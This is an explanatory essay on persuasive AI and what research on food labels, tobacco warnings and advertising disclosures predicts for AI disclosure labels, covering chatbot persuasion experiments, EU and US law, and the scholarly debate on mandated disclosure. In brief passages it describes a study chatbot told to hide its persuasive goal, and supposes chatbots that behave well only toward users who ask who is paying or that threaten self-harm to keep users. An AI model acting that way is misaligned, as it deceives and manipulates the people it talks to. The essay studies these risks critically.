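# What research on food labels, tobacco warnings and advertising disclosures predicts for labels on persuasive AI

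## What a label on persuasive AI could tell people

Persuasive AI is software whose output is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, such as a chatbot that argues for a policy or a shopping assistant that recommends a product. A label on persuasive AI tells people something about a message that they might otherwise miss: that software produced it, that someone paid for it, that it draws on their personal data, or that its operator wants something from them. The European Union and some American states now require such labels. Researchers have had decades to measure the effects of the labels governments put on food, cigarettes and advertisements, but most experiments on AI labels date from 2025 or later.

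In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach, for example, may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same session. A label for manipulation would therefore be harder to apply than a label for AI authorship, because an inspector can check whether software wrote a message, but someone has to judge whether it is manipulative and defend that judgment.

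### One chatbot, four notices

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a study from the last week of July 2026 in which 1,500 British adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Participants knew that the contact came from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal. The table shows four things a notice on such a chatbot might have told them, with invented wording, and adds an imaginary shopping assistant that recommends running shoes.

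| Kind of notice | On the campaign chatbot | On the shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-source label**: AI made the content, or the user is talking to an AI | "You are talking to an AI system." | "You are talking to an AI system." |
| **Sponsorship label**: someone paid for the message or the promotion | "The campaign for this policy paid for this chat." | "The maker of this shoe pays us for each sale." |
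| **Targeting disclosure**: the message fits the person's data, personality or emotional state | "We adapt this chat to your age and voting habits." | "We picked this shoe because you seem worried about injuries." |
| **Intent disclosure**: what the system is trying to make the user believe or do, and by what method | "This chatbot's job is to raise your support for the policy, using facts and evidence, without telling you so." | "This assistant's job is to sell you the shoe today, by stressing low stock." |

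The four questions are independent. A human shop assistant can earn a commission, an AI can give unpaid advice, and a paid message can reach a million people unaltered. So a label that truthfully identifies the source as an AI leaves the other three questions unanswered.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested two versions of a label. One group saw an AI-source label, another saw that label plus an intent disclosure quoting the chatbot's actual instructions, and a third saw no notice. They measured the attitude shift, which is the change in a person's stated view from before to after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI-source label alone, and 6.3 with the intent disclosure added.

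A shift of 12 or 13 points is a lot for one short chat, but the researchers chose conditions that favoured a large shift. They took their 60 issues from a larger British experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, keeping those on which people had moved most, and used that experiment's most effective prompt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe other work with similar results. Lin and colleagues found in 2025 that short conversations with AI can change political attitudes, and in some studies the change lasted for weeks. Teams led by Salvi and by Schoenegger reported the same year that leading models could match or outperform human persuaders.

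These studies mostly do not measure behavior. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that most researchers in the field define persuasion as a short-term change of attitude, measured by surveys just before and just after the attempt to persuade. A person whose attitude moves 12 points on a scale may or may not vote differently. It is safer to treat the figures as good evidence that conversational AI changes stated opinions, and as weaker evidence that it changes votes or purchases.

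### Three older families of label

Most of what researchers know about labels comes from three families, and their designers had different purposes.

Facts panels are tables of measured quantities that the reader has to interpret. The best-known is the Nutrition Facts box, which American food packages have carried since 1994 under a 1990 law. It was meant to let shoppers compare products and plan a diet. Because many shoppers found the numbers hard to interpret, some governments later adopted interpretive labels, which also provide a judgement, such as a grade, a traffic light, or Chile's black octagon for products high in sugar.

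Warning labels state a harm or risk in words or pictures. American cigarette packs have carried one since 1966, originally worded only as a caution that smoking "may be hazardous". Canada added photographs to its warnings in 2001. Early warnings served mainly to inform people, while the later pictorial ones were clearly meant to discourage smoking.

Advertising disclosures have a more modest purpose. They let people recognise an advertisement and apply whatever scepticism they have towards sales pitches. A label such as "paid promotion" is not expected to stop people buying the product.

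An AI-source label fits none of these types of label well. It describes how something was made, as a "Made in Portugal" stamp does, and doesn't give a quantity or judgement, name a harm or identify who paid. Evidence from tobacco warnings therefore applies poorly to it. Sponsorship labels on chatbots derive directly from advertising disclosures. Disclosures of intent fall between advertising disclosures and warnings, and are more like warnings when the stated intent is more alarming.

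A box of cereal contains the same sugar for every buyer, but a conversation with an AI also changes as it goes on, so a notice written beforehand has to describe something that does not yet exist. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons why these conversations create a new kind of risk: the system can adjust its approach to each reply in real time, long exchanges allow influence in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews more than a small fraction of the output.

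### From notice to behaviour

A label changes what someone does only if that person sees it, understands it, believes it, learns something new from it and acts on it. If 80% of the people who reach each of these five steps pass it, about 33% (0.8⁵) end up acting. The 80% is an assumption, but the calculation shows how a label with no obvious flaw can have a small effect.

In the British chatbot experiment, participants in the label group saw a card before the chat and a banner that stayed on screen throughout, and 97.8% correctly recalled the label afterwards. A campaign that would prefer its audience not to think much about the label has little reason to display it so prominently.

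People may understand a label differently because "AI" does not mean the same thing to everyone. Wardle and colleagues argue that people have a mental model of what the machine has access to and whose interests it serves, so one person may see expertise where another sees scripted corporate messaging. They draw on transcripts from an earlier study in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. One participant told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." An AI-source label gives someone with that view a reason to discount the argument, but it may make the argument more credible to someone who imagines a neutral machine that has read everything.

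People seem to believe authorship labels, even false ones. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) summarises an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans each read a policy argument written by GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought the author was.

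The British label was prominent and true, but it told almost nobody anything new. When asked afterwards whom they had been talking to, 98 to 99% of participants in every group, including the one shown no label, said an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label.

In the American experiment, the label changed people's beliefs about who or what wrote the text, but support for the policies did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did judgements of the text's accuracy or willingness to share it. A reasonable explanation is that an argument about importing prescription drugs does not get worse because software wrote it, so a reader can believe the label and still have no reason to change her mind. Few people have settled views on the topics tested, such as salaries for college athletes, so the result may not apply to issues that people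 are already angry about.

A label can fail because people already know the information on it, and making it larger will not fix that. It can also fail because the information is new to them but irrelevant to their decision, in which case the label needs different content.

### Persuasion knowledge and reactance

The persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, is the usual starting point for explaining why the intent disclosure might have worked where the AI-source label did not. Persuasion knowledge is a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them, and of how. In the model, people respond to a message by drawing on this awareness and on what they know about the topic and the persuader. The decisive moment, which Friestad and Wright called a change of meaning, comes when a person starts to see part of a message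 as a tactic. For example, a shopping assistant's remark that only two pairs are left in your size seems like useful stock information until you learn that the operator put it there to hurry you.

In Friestad and Wright's model, people who spot a tactic "cope" with it, which can include buying the advertised shoes anyway because they are good shoes. The model predicts that a notice matters most when it reveals a purpose that people had not already worked out. An AI-source label would therefore have little effect, because knowing that a machine is talking does not tell people its purpose. Consistent with this, British participants who read the chatbot's instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, while those who saw only the AI-source label were not. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured this awareness after participants had reported their final attitudes,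 so the results cannot establish that it caused the smaller shift in attitudes.

Psychological reactance is the other idea that recurs in this literature. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel a threat to their freedom of choice become motivated to restore it, often by doing or believing the opposite of what someone is pressing on them. Researchers usually look for anger and silent counterarguing together as signs of reactance. A label that exposes pressure from a campaign may turn people against the campaign, but they may turn against the label itself if it sounds like an order, which is a persistent concern with stern health warnings.

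Only half of this pattern appeared in the chatbot experiment. People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more in their heads, but they were not significantly angrier, and anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group. They seemed to be evaluating a sales pitch more than defending their freedom.

### When the producer changes the product

A label can also work without any of the five steps if it leads a company to change its product to avoid a bad label or earn a better one. Food researchers call this reformulation. When the United States began requiring food makers to list trans fat in 2006, many of them took it out of their recipes, and shoppers who never read the label ate less of it.

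Operators of persuasive AI might do the same, but the evidence so far is only indirect. The campaign in the British experiment was fictional, so the experiment could not test whether a real one would change its chatbot. Participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it than those who saw only the AI-source label. The AI-source label alone had no such effect. A real campaign that expected this reaction would have a reason to delete the line telling its chatbot to hide the goal.

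An operator would also have a reason to describe its goal in flattering terms. A laboratory can check a sugar figure, but an intent disclosure depends on what the operator reports, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. An operator could also have its chatbot respond to the label, an option cereal makers never had. The researchers kept information about the notices from the server that ran the chatbot, so the chatbot could not adjust to them. A commercial operator faces no such restriction, and its chatbot could try to disarm users by readily admitting that it has a point of view.

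Producers can also leave the market. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, as new rules on its transparency and targeting took effect.

### Which rules require which notice

The broadest legal duty to label AI is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its paragraphs matter most for persuasion, and the European Commission's *Article 50* page gives their current wording.

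Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. This mark is for detection software, and a reader may never see it. Article 50(4) requires organisations that use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text doesn't need a disclosure if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

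Legislators delayed only one of these duties, the machine-readable marking, and only for older systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. That date has passed, so all three paragraphs now apply in full. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two.

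How much persuasion this covers depends on details in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding but show how the Commission reads the law. The Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases that leave almost no doubt. In an unlabelled group, 98% recognised a chatbot unaided, but they were adults who take online surveys, and the Commission also has children, elderly people and people with disabilities in mind. One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. Riskier settings, such as financial advice or companion chatbots, are likely to need reminders, and a line buried in the terms and conditions does not count. The Commission also cautions against showing so many notices that people stop seeing them.

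The gaps mostly concern persuasion. The Commission reads the text rule in Article 50(4) as excluding ordinary advertising copy, unless the copy makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. The rule also excludes a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, because nobody has published it, though under Article 50(1) the user should still be told that the source is an AI. A video of a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product needs a deepfake label, but that label discloses the origin of the images, not the sponsor. The guidelines go further only for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating), which should disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. Apart from a separate duty for emotion recognition, Article 50 doesn't require disclosure of targeting or intent.

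Political advertising has fuller rules. EU Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a sponsorship label that identifies them as political advertisements and names the sponsor. Advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also disclose the main parameters and logic of their targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who would like AI rules to follow this model, note that the regulation does not cover AI chatbots. For commerce, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes closest to an intent rule, since it treats hiding the commercial intent of a practice as misleading unless the context makes that intent plain. But a trader can comply by making clear that a message is selling something, without disclosing the script.

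The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive practices, and its Endorsement Guides explain how the ban applies to paid recommendations. Endorsers must clearly disclose a connection with the seller, such as payment, free goods or a family tie, if the audience would not expect it and it would affect how much weight they give the endorsement. This applies in any medium, so in theory it covers a chatbot whose operator takes money for its recommendations. Separate rules require broadcasters to say who paid for what they air, and federal election law requires "paid for by" notices on much campaign advertising.

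Two 2023 bills, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, would have required AI-source labels nationally but did not pass, according to Stanford HAI. California already had a law, passed in 2018 and in force since July 2019, that made it illegal to use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under that law and does not have to disclose the bot's instructions.

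## Four views of what disclosure achieves

California's bot law treats a clear label as enough, on the view that once people know they are dealing with a bot, what they buy or how they vote is their own choice. Many public health officials and consumer lawyers think about labels this way. Others argue that people ignore most labels, that labels matter mainly because companies react to them, or that labels give governments an easy way to avoid stronger rules. Scholars developed these views by studying disclosure in mortgages, restaurants, medicine and cigarettes, mostly before chatbots could persuade people, so applying them to AI is a prediction.

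### People have a right to know

The World Health Organization treats information about tobacco as a matter of rights. Its guidelines on Article 11 of its tobacco convention, which covers packaging, start from the principle that everyone should know what tobacco does to health, how addictive it is and that it can kill. They add that many people worldwide are not fully aware of this. Separate WHO guidelines on public education derive the duty to inform from the rights to life, health and education. On this reasoning, governments have a duty to warn smokers whether or not they quit.

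Most governments have joined the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which had 183 parties in March 2026, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026). The convention requires warnings to cover at least 30% of a pack's main display areas, and its guidelines recommend 50% or more, according to Tobacco Labels' *Global Tobacco Labelling Laws*.

For persuasive AI, the argument would be that people have a right to know who is trying to change their minds and on whose behalf. The operator has this information but little reason to volunteer it. On this view, the law should require a label because it costs little and leaves people free to continue the conversation.

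Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, describe economists' standard explanation for why companies stay silent. Typically, the seller knows more than the buyer and wants something different, so sellers advertise their products' strengths and keep quiet about the faults. Buyers could pay someone else to find the faults, but other buyers can then copy their choices for free, so too few people pay. A disclosure rule gives buyers the missing information without telling them what to buy. Diners who want to lose weight can use the calorie count on a menu, and the rest can ignore it. An efficiency standard for appliances, by contrast, may leave everybody with a machine that works less well.

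Loewenstein and his co-authors also separate facts that someone can check, such as a calorie count, from facts that nobody can, such as whether a doctor sincerely believes that a clinical trial suits a patient. The law can at most make the doctor reveal the referral fee. A chatbot's advice is closer to the doctor's case, which favours sponsorship labels and intent disclosures over any promise that the advice is unbiased. A chatbot is easier to check than a doctor, however, because an auditor can read the instructions its operator wrote, though not everything that training has put into the model.

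The EU's AI Act follows the same logic in not requiring disclosure when it is obvious that people are dealing with AI, since they don't need a label for what they already know. Tobacco law has no such exception, so cigarette packs carry a warning even for buyers who already know the risks.

That difference points to a second purpose, steering people's behaviour, which talk of informed choice tends to obscure. Bubb's *TMI?* (2015) distinguishes disclosures that inform people from disclosures that push them in a particular direction. It quotes a 1994 US Institute of Medicine report, which stated openly that the main aim of tobacco regulation was to discourage smoking, especially among the young, and not to promote informed choice. The WHO makes a practical case for warnings as well as one about rights. Its *Tobacco industry tactics* (2019) defends large graphic warnings because studies link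 them to less smoking.

A label meant to change behaviour needs a different defence from one meant to inform. Bubb, a law professor at New York University, looked at a survey in which smokers estimated how many of every 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness. The right answer is about 50, and 41.5% of them guessed too low. A frightening picture raises everybody's estimate, so it would correct that 41.5% and make the other 58.5% less accurate. Its supporters therefore have to argue that the behaviour itself is bad for people, which is easy to show for smoking but much harder for listening to a chatbot. An alarming label about manipulation might protect trusting users but also lead suspicious ones to dismiss sound advice.

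### People do not use what they are told

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject the premise that more information produces better decisions. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates for businesses ranging from pawnshops to dog breeders. In their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they call mandated disclosure possibly "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law."

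They accept that information often helps people, but they think a law fails when it makes an expert give a standard set of facts to a novice who faces an unfamiliar and complicated decision. For such a law to work, the lawmaker has to choose the right facts, the company has to present them usefully, and the customer has to read, understand and apply them. They think these conditions rarely all hold, and that better drafting will not fix the method, because many people do not want to make the decision at all. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on how much they wanted information and 33 on how much they wanted to decide for themselves.

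Long disclosures are also harder to take in. The warnings that American police read to suspects about their rights average 96 words, and one researcher put the most that people can take in at under 75. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this problem overload. They call the growing number of disclosures accumulation, a problem that no single label can solve. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they describe a mortgage form that the American consumer finance regulator carefully redesigned. The form did well in laboratory tests, but a real borrower receives it as one of at least 50 forms, in a stack that can exceed a hundred pages. They compare attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes a few animals, and no single agency can reduce the total number of disclosures.

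Lawmakers keep adding disclosure mandates because they are easy to pass. They cost the treasury almost nothing, companies prefer them to stricter regulation, and if one fails, somebody can always propose a better version. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which made lenders disclose interest rates and fees, passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that governments should presume against disclosure mandates and drop failed ones without waiting for a substitute, just as doctors were right to give up bloodletting before they had a cure. For problems that need a response, they suggest considering ratings, expert advice, sensible defaults and prohibition of choices that too often end in disaster.

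The overload critique hardly applies to an AI-source label, which is a few words long and requires no calculation. The accumulation critique probably does apply if every chatbot, advertisement and synthetic video carries a notice. They also observe that a clear, specific disclosure is easiest to write when people already know the fact, as with cigarette warnings. This point is more awkward for AI-source labels, since the one in the British chatbot experiment was clear and specific but told people something they already knew.

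Eric Orts, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, replied in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book overreaches. He asks what is so wrong with Energy Star labels, fuel economy figures and greenhouse gas reporting. His counterexamples of driver's licences and tax returns are weak because they give information to officials, who have the training and authority to use it, while the book is about ordinary people. He is more convincing on the long iTunes terms and conditions pictured in the book. Private lawyers wrote much of that text to protect the company, so people's failure to read it is poor evidence against a short notice that a regulator designed.

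Bubb accepts much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique of disclosure but rejects their presumption against it. He points out that the critique applies to disclosures meant for slow, deliberate reasoning, while some labels work on quick intuition. A calorie count on a menu, for example, may simply remind people about calories. He also discusses restaurant hygiene grades, which seemed to improve health in Los Angeles, though a later study found no benefit in San Diego or New York. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and a New York restaurant's score one year barely predicted its score the next. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take this as proof that accurate grading is hard, whereas Bubb asks what Los Angeles did better.

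Bubb's question is the more useful one, but answering it requires evidence that governments seldom collect. He notes that laboratory tests don't reliably predict how a disclosure will perform, and that regulators generally don't run field tests. When the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its fuel economy labels, it admitted that it might not know their effect on car purchases until they were in use. AI regulators now face much the same uncertainty about labels on persuasive AI.

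### Companies react even when customers do not

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency at Harvard, studied many of the same policies and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their *Full Disclosure* (2007) examined eighteen policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Some of the policies still worked well, largely because of what the companies did.

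Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call this process an action cycle. Customers see and understand new information and change what they choose. The company notices, works out why, and improves its product to win them back. In Los Angeles County, for example, restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. According to *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Full Disclosure*, early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Kitchens became cleaner, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses, so even diners who never looked at the grades benefited.

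On this view, companies watch their sales and reputations far more closely than customers read labels, and one change to a product reaches every customer. A label can therefore do a lot of good even if only a few customers read it, and a study that looks only at readers will miss most of its effect.

Loewenstein and colleagues think that companies sometimes react to disclosure even when customers barely do. They call this the telltale heart effect, after Edgar Allan Poe's story about a murderer who confesses because he imagines the police can hear his victim's heart beating. They suspect that sellers overestimate how many people are paying attention, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. For example, American rules on hazardous chemicals at work seem to have influenced employers' decisions more than employees', particularly where a union could interpret the information. Loewenstein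 and colleagues doubt that the effect will always last, because sellers may eventually notice that few customers care.

Disclosure may change companies' behavior even without guilt or misjudgment, though, because a company that expects bad publicity has good reason to act before it comes. Weil and colleagues report that some chemical companies cut toxic pollution before the public or the press had responded to a new reporting rule.

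Disclosure requirements can also make organizations behave worse. Hospitals that have to publish some safety figures may neglect the risks they don't report, or discourage high-risk patients. Disclosure can also make an adviser less scrupulous, an effect that psychologists call moral licensing. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a survey in which people imagined earning $50 if someone they advised overestimated the number of jelly beans in a jar. They judged it less unethical to exaggerate the number when the other person knew about the bonus. Moral licensing may not apply to a chatbot itself, but a sponsorship label could make the people who write its instructions feel entitled to have it sell more aggressively, though nobody has established this for AI.

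Ben-Shahar and Schneider object that a few careful readers can discipline a company on everyone else's behalf only if the company cannot tell readers from non-readers. They cite the cable company Comcast, whose contract let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration by writing in within 30 days, so only those who read the small print benefited. A restaurant serves all its diners from the same kitchen, whether or not they check its grade, but a chatbot can treat each user differently. An operator could have it behave impeccably towards anyone who asks who is paying and keep pressing everyone else. This is a serious reason to doubt that the Los Angeles result would carry over to AI.

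A label also has to differ between companies to give them something to compete over. A restaurant can raise its grade from a C to an A, but an AI-source label is the same on an honest chatbot and a deceptive one, and an operator can avoid it only by not using AI. On this view, AI-source labels should achieve little and intent disclosures more, because an operator that gives its chatbot decent instructions would look better than its rivals.

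Such an operator might also help the rule last. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, another chapter of *Full Disclosure*, explains that disclosure laws tend to follow a scandal and then weaken, because a few companies bear the costs and lobby hard while the benefits are spread thinly over the public. The laws last longer when some companies gain from them or users organise. Some food manufacturers came to support national nutrition labels, which spared them a patchwork of state rules and helped them sell healthier products.

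Bubb finds *Full Disclosure* a little optimistic. The book rates six of the eight policies it examines most closely as moderately or highly effective, and he doubts that three-quarters of all disclosure mandates would be that effective. He adds that the book rarely compares disclosure with the alternatives.

### Labels can make the problem look like the customer's fault

*The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) starts from that comparison. The "i" stands for individual and the "s" for system. Someone who sees obesity in the i-frame asks how to help people choose better food, perhaps with a calorie label, while someone who sees it in the s-frame asks which taxes, rules and business practices shape what people eat. Chater and Loewenstein had long believed that behavioural science could solve many social problems cheaply without changing the system, but in this paper they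 call that belief "a mistake".

Chater and Loewenstein argue that measures aimed at individuals have had disappointingly modest results. They also argue that research on such measures leads academics and policymakers to see a problem as one of individual behaviour, which draws support away from changes to the system, and that companies know this. In a passage that Oxfam quoted on its blog, they write that promoting the i-frame, the focus on individual behaviour, is a long-established aim of corporate opponents of regulation and taxation. They conclude that behavioural scientists should weigh how their work affects the chances of systemic reform, and that more of them should work on such reform directly.

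Loewenstein, who also helped to name the telltale heart effect, had raised this worry by 2010. After a White House memo by Cass Sunstein urged agencies to make more use of disclosure, Legal Planet's *Using Disclosure as a Smokescreen* (2010) cited Loewenstein's warning in a newspaper article against expecting disclosure to replace "more muscular forms of regulation". In 2014, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman reviewed the evidence and described themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, but told policymakers to watch for cases where it takes the place of more effective rules.

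Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain how this displacement could happen. Legislators who have passed a disclosure rule may feel they have dealt with the problem and move on. Disclosure can also weaken existing protection. American courts can strike down an oppressive contract term partly because the company hid it, but a company that gave the customer the required form has not hidden the term. California's bot law similarly protects an operator who discloses the bot. That protection is reasonable in a law about deception over identity, but it would be a bad model for a law about manipulation, because an operator could disclose the manipulation and continue it.

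In a published reply to Chater and Loewenstein, *The real cause of our complicity*, Hertwig (2023) agrees that behavioural scientists helped corporations to blame social problems on individual weakness, but thinks the critique should have gone further into the field's own preoccupation with that weakness. Gal and Rucker (2023), in another reply, *Behavioral winter*, wonder whether behavioural science has much to offer once it turns to systems. Some other respondents dispute the history, saying that governments wanted behavioural measures to complement taxes and regulation, and others argue that systemic change needs pressure from many individuals.

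The last of these points matters for labels because a disclosure can create that pressure. People who read the British chatbot's instructions supported penalties more strongly. This is one result from a fictional campaign, but it is evidence against the idea that disclosure leaves people satisfied.

Disclosure displaces a stronger rule only if that rule would otherwise have passed, which is hard to show. Companies also don't always welcome disclosure as the milder option. *Full Disclosure* recounts how American doctors and hospitals lobbied hard against public reporting of medical mistakes after the Institute of Medicine called for it in 1999, and the proposal failed. They would have had no reason to fight it if disclosure were always harmless to those who have to disclose.

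### How far the views are compatible

Much of this disagreement is about what a label is for. A right to know does not depend on what people do with the knowledge, so evidence that labels leave behaviour unchanged can't refute the WHO's principle, though it does undermine the claim that labels protect people. A government could consistently require AI-source labels out of respect for users without expecting the labels to achieve anything else.

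The view that customers ignore labels is also compatible with the view that companies respond to them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that a very simple label can work, and cite the Los Angeles grades as an example. But they cannot accept the action cycle as a general model, because it requires enough customers to respond, and they think that seldom happens. Only the telltale heart effect doesn't depend on customers responding, and its proponents are unsure that it lasts.

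Loewenstein's two positions are consistent, because a label that makes companies improve their products is itself a change to the system. Supporters of disclosure also accept that it has limits. Weil and colleagues think a ban may be better where people's varied responses would leave an unacceptable hazard in place, such as mercury in food. Bubb adds that when experts know what is good for nearly everyone, a direct rule will often work better than a label that tries to steer people toward it. Some AI practices may meet Bubb's condition, such as a companion chatbot threatening self-harm to stop a user from leaving. Ordinary political argument does not, because nobody can say which conclusion is good for everyone.

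### The questions that divide them

Five disagreements remain that evidence could help to settle.

- Do people behave differently after they see a label? Those who want labels to protect people need at least some of them to. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect little change where the decision is complicated, and Chater and Loewenstein expect modest effects at best.
- Do sellers change, and for the better? Fung and colleagues would look for cleaner kitchens or, in the case of AI, more honest instructions. Moral licensing and selective good behaviour towards careful users would count against them.
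- Which information matters? If people have a right to know what they are dealing with, an AI-source label satisfies part of it. If the aim is to change a decision or embarrass an operator, the label probably has to reveal who paid, what data the system used or what it is trying to achieve.
- Do the effects last? Users may stop noticing a label, which is wear-out. Sellers may also discover that nobody is looking, or persuade legislators to weaken the rule once the scandal behind it has faded.
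- Does a label displace stronger rules? Chater and Loewenstein fear that it does, while a label that exposes bad conduct could instead build support for a ban. The answer may differ between the public, who might feel reassured or angry, and legislators, who might simply feel finished.

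## Whether calorie labels and cigarette warnings change behaviour

Calorie counts on menus and pictures on cigarette packs are among the most thoroughly tested labels, so they offer a good check on the claim that people ignore the information they are given. The results depend a lot on whether researchers measure awareness, intention or behaviour, because a label can affect one without affecting the others. For example, someone can notice a calorie count and resolve to eat less, but still order a high-calorie meal.

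### Eleven calories in a 600-calorie meal

*Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review published by Cochrane. It covers 25 studies that compared labelled with unlabelled food or drink. The studies recorded what people chose or ate, which is better evidence than what people say they plan to do. Most took place in real restaurants, cafeterias and supermarkets.

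In sixteen randomised studies with 9,850 participants, calorie labels lowered the energy in what people selected by an average of 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much meals vary). To convert this to calories, the reviewers used a British diet survey and assumed an average meal of 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185. That gives a reduction of 11 calories, or 1.8% of the meal, with a plausible range of 6 to 15 calories. The reviewers gave this evidence their highest grade for certainty, so this small effect is probably real.

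Their estimate for what people ate is larger, at 35 calories or 5.9%, but it deserves less weight because it comes from eight laboratory studies in which people saw the labels for less than a day, and the reviewers had significant concerns about bias in all but one. People who know a researcher is watching them eat may pay more attention to a calorie count than they would in a pub.

Clarke and colleagues think that even a small reduction could matter if it applied to a whole population. That is reasonable, because a menu label costs little and reaches everyone who orders. But it holds only if people do not make up the 11 calories later in the day, which studies of single meals cannot show. Participants in most of the 25 studies were also mainly well-off, whereas obesity in rich countries is more common among the poor.

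### From noticing to using

Since April 2022, food businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to show calories on their menus and remind customers that adults need around 2,000 a day. For *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024) interviewed customers leaving 330 cafés, pubs, restaurants and other outlets in four parts of the country. They spoke to 3,308 people in 2021, before the rule took effect, and 3,270 in 2022.

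The rule raised the share of customers who noticed calorie information from 16.5% to 31.8%. Customers also became somewhat better at estimating how many calories they had bought, although their estimates were still more than 200 calories too low on average.

The average customer's purchase rose from 1,007 calories before the rule to 1,081 after it. Adjusting for differences such as the type of outlet and the time of day reduced the increase to 11 calories, with a margin of error from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50.

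The University of Liverpool's press release on this research, *Study evaluates impact of mandatory calorie labelling in England's out-of-home food sector*, puts the share of customers who used the labels at 22%. That is too high, because it counts only the 959 customers who noticed a label, 209 of whom used it. Those 209 were about 6% of all 3,270 customers. Before the rule, about 2% of customers (77 of 3,308) used calorie information, so the rule added roughly four users per hundred customers.

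Across both years, 87% of customers who used the calorie information said they had used it to pick something with fewer calories. The rule therefore led about 3.5 more customers in every hundred to do so. If we assume that each of them gave up 200 calories, the average purchase would fall by only 7 calories.

A survey with a margin of error of almost 40 calories either way could not detect a fall of 7. The result is consistent with the Cochrane review, since a 1.8% cut in a 1,007-calorie meal is about 18 calories, which is within the margin. It does count against Cochrane's previous review, in 2018, which estimated a reduction of about 47 calories, with a lot of uncertainty, because a fall of that size lies outside the margin.

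Comparing two years cannot prove what the rule did, particularly because the first interviews took place soon after England lifted its Covid restrictions. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy in out-of-home food*, which uses annual surveys in several countries, reports that the share of respondents in England who noticed calorie information rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022. But the share also rose in comparison places without such a rule, and England's increase was only 4.8 percentage points larger.

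Some customers may not have noticed calorie labels because the menus they saw didn't have any. Eric Robinson, one of the researchers on the customer survey, says in the Liverpool press release that many businesses did not label their menus as recommended and some did not label them at all. Better enforcement would presumably lead more customers to notice the labels, but it might do less to increase the number who use them. The people who already notice labels are probably those who care most about calories, and nearly four in five of them still don't act on the information.

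Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, used records from about 7,500 people in Great Britain who logged the food they bought away from home between January and November 2022. To compare England with places the rule had not affected, they used only the smaller outlets in Scotland and Wales, because several big chains had put calorie counts on their menus there too.

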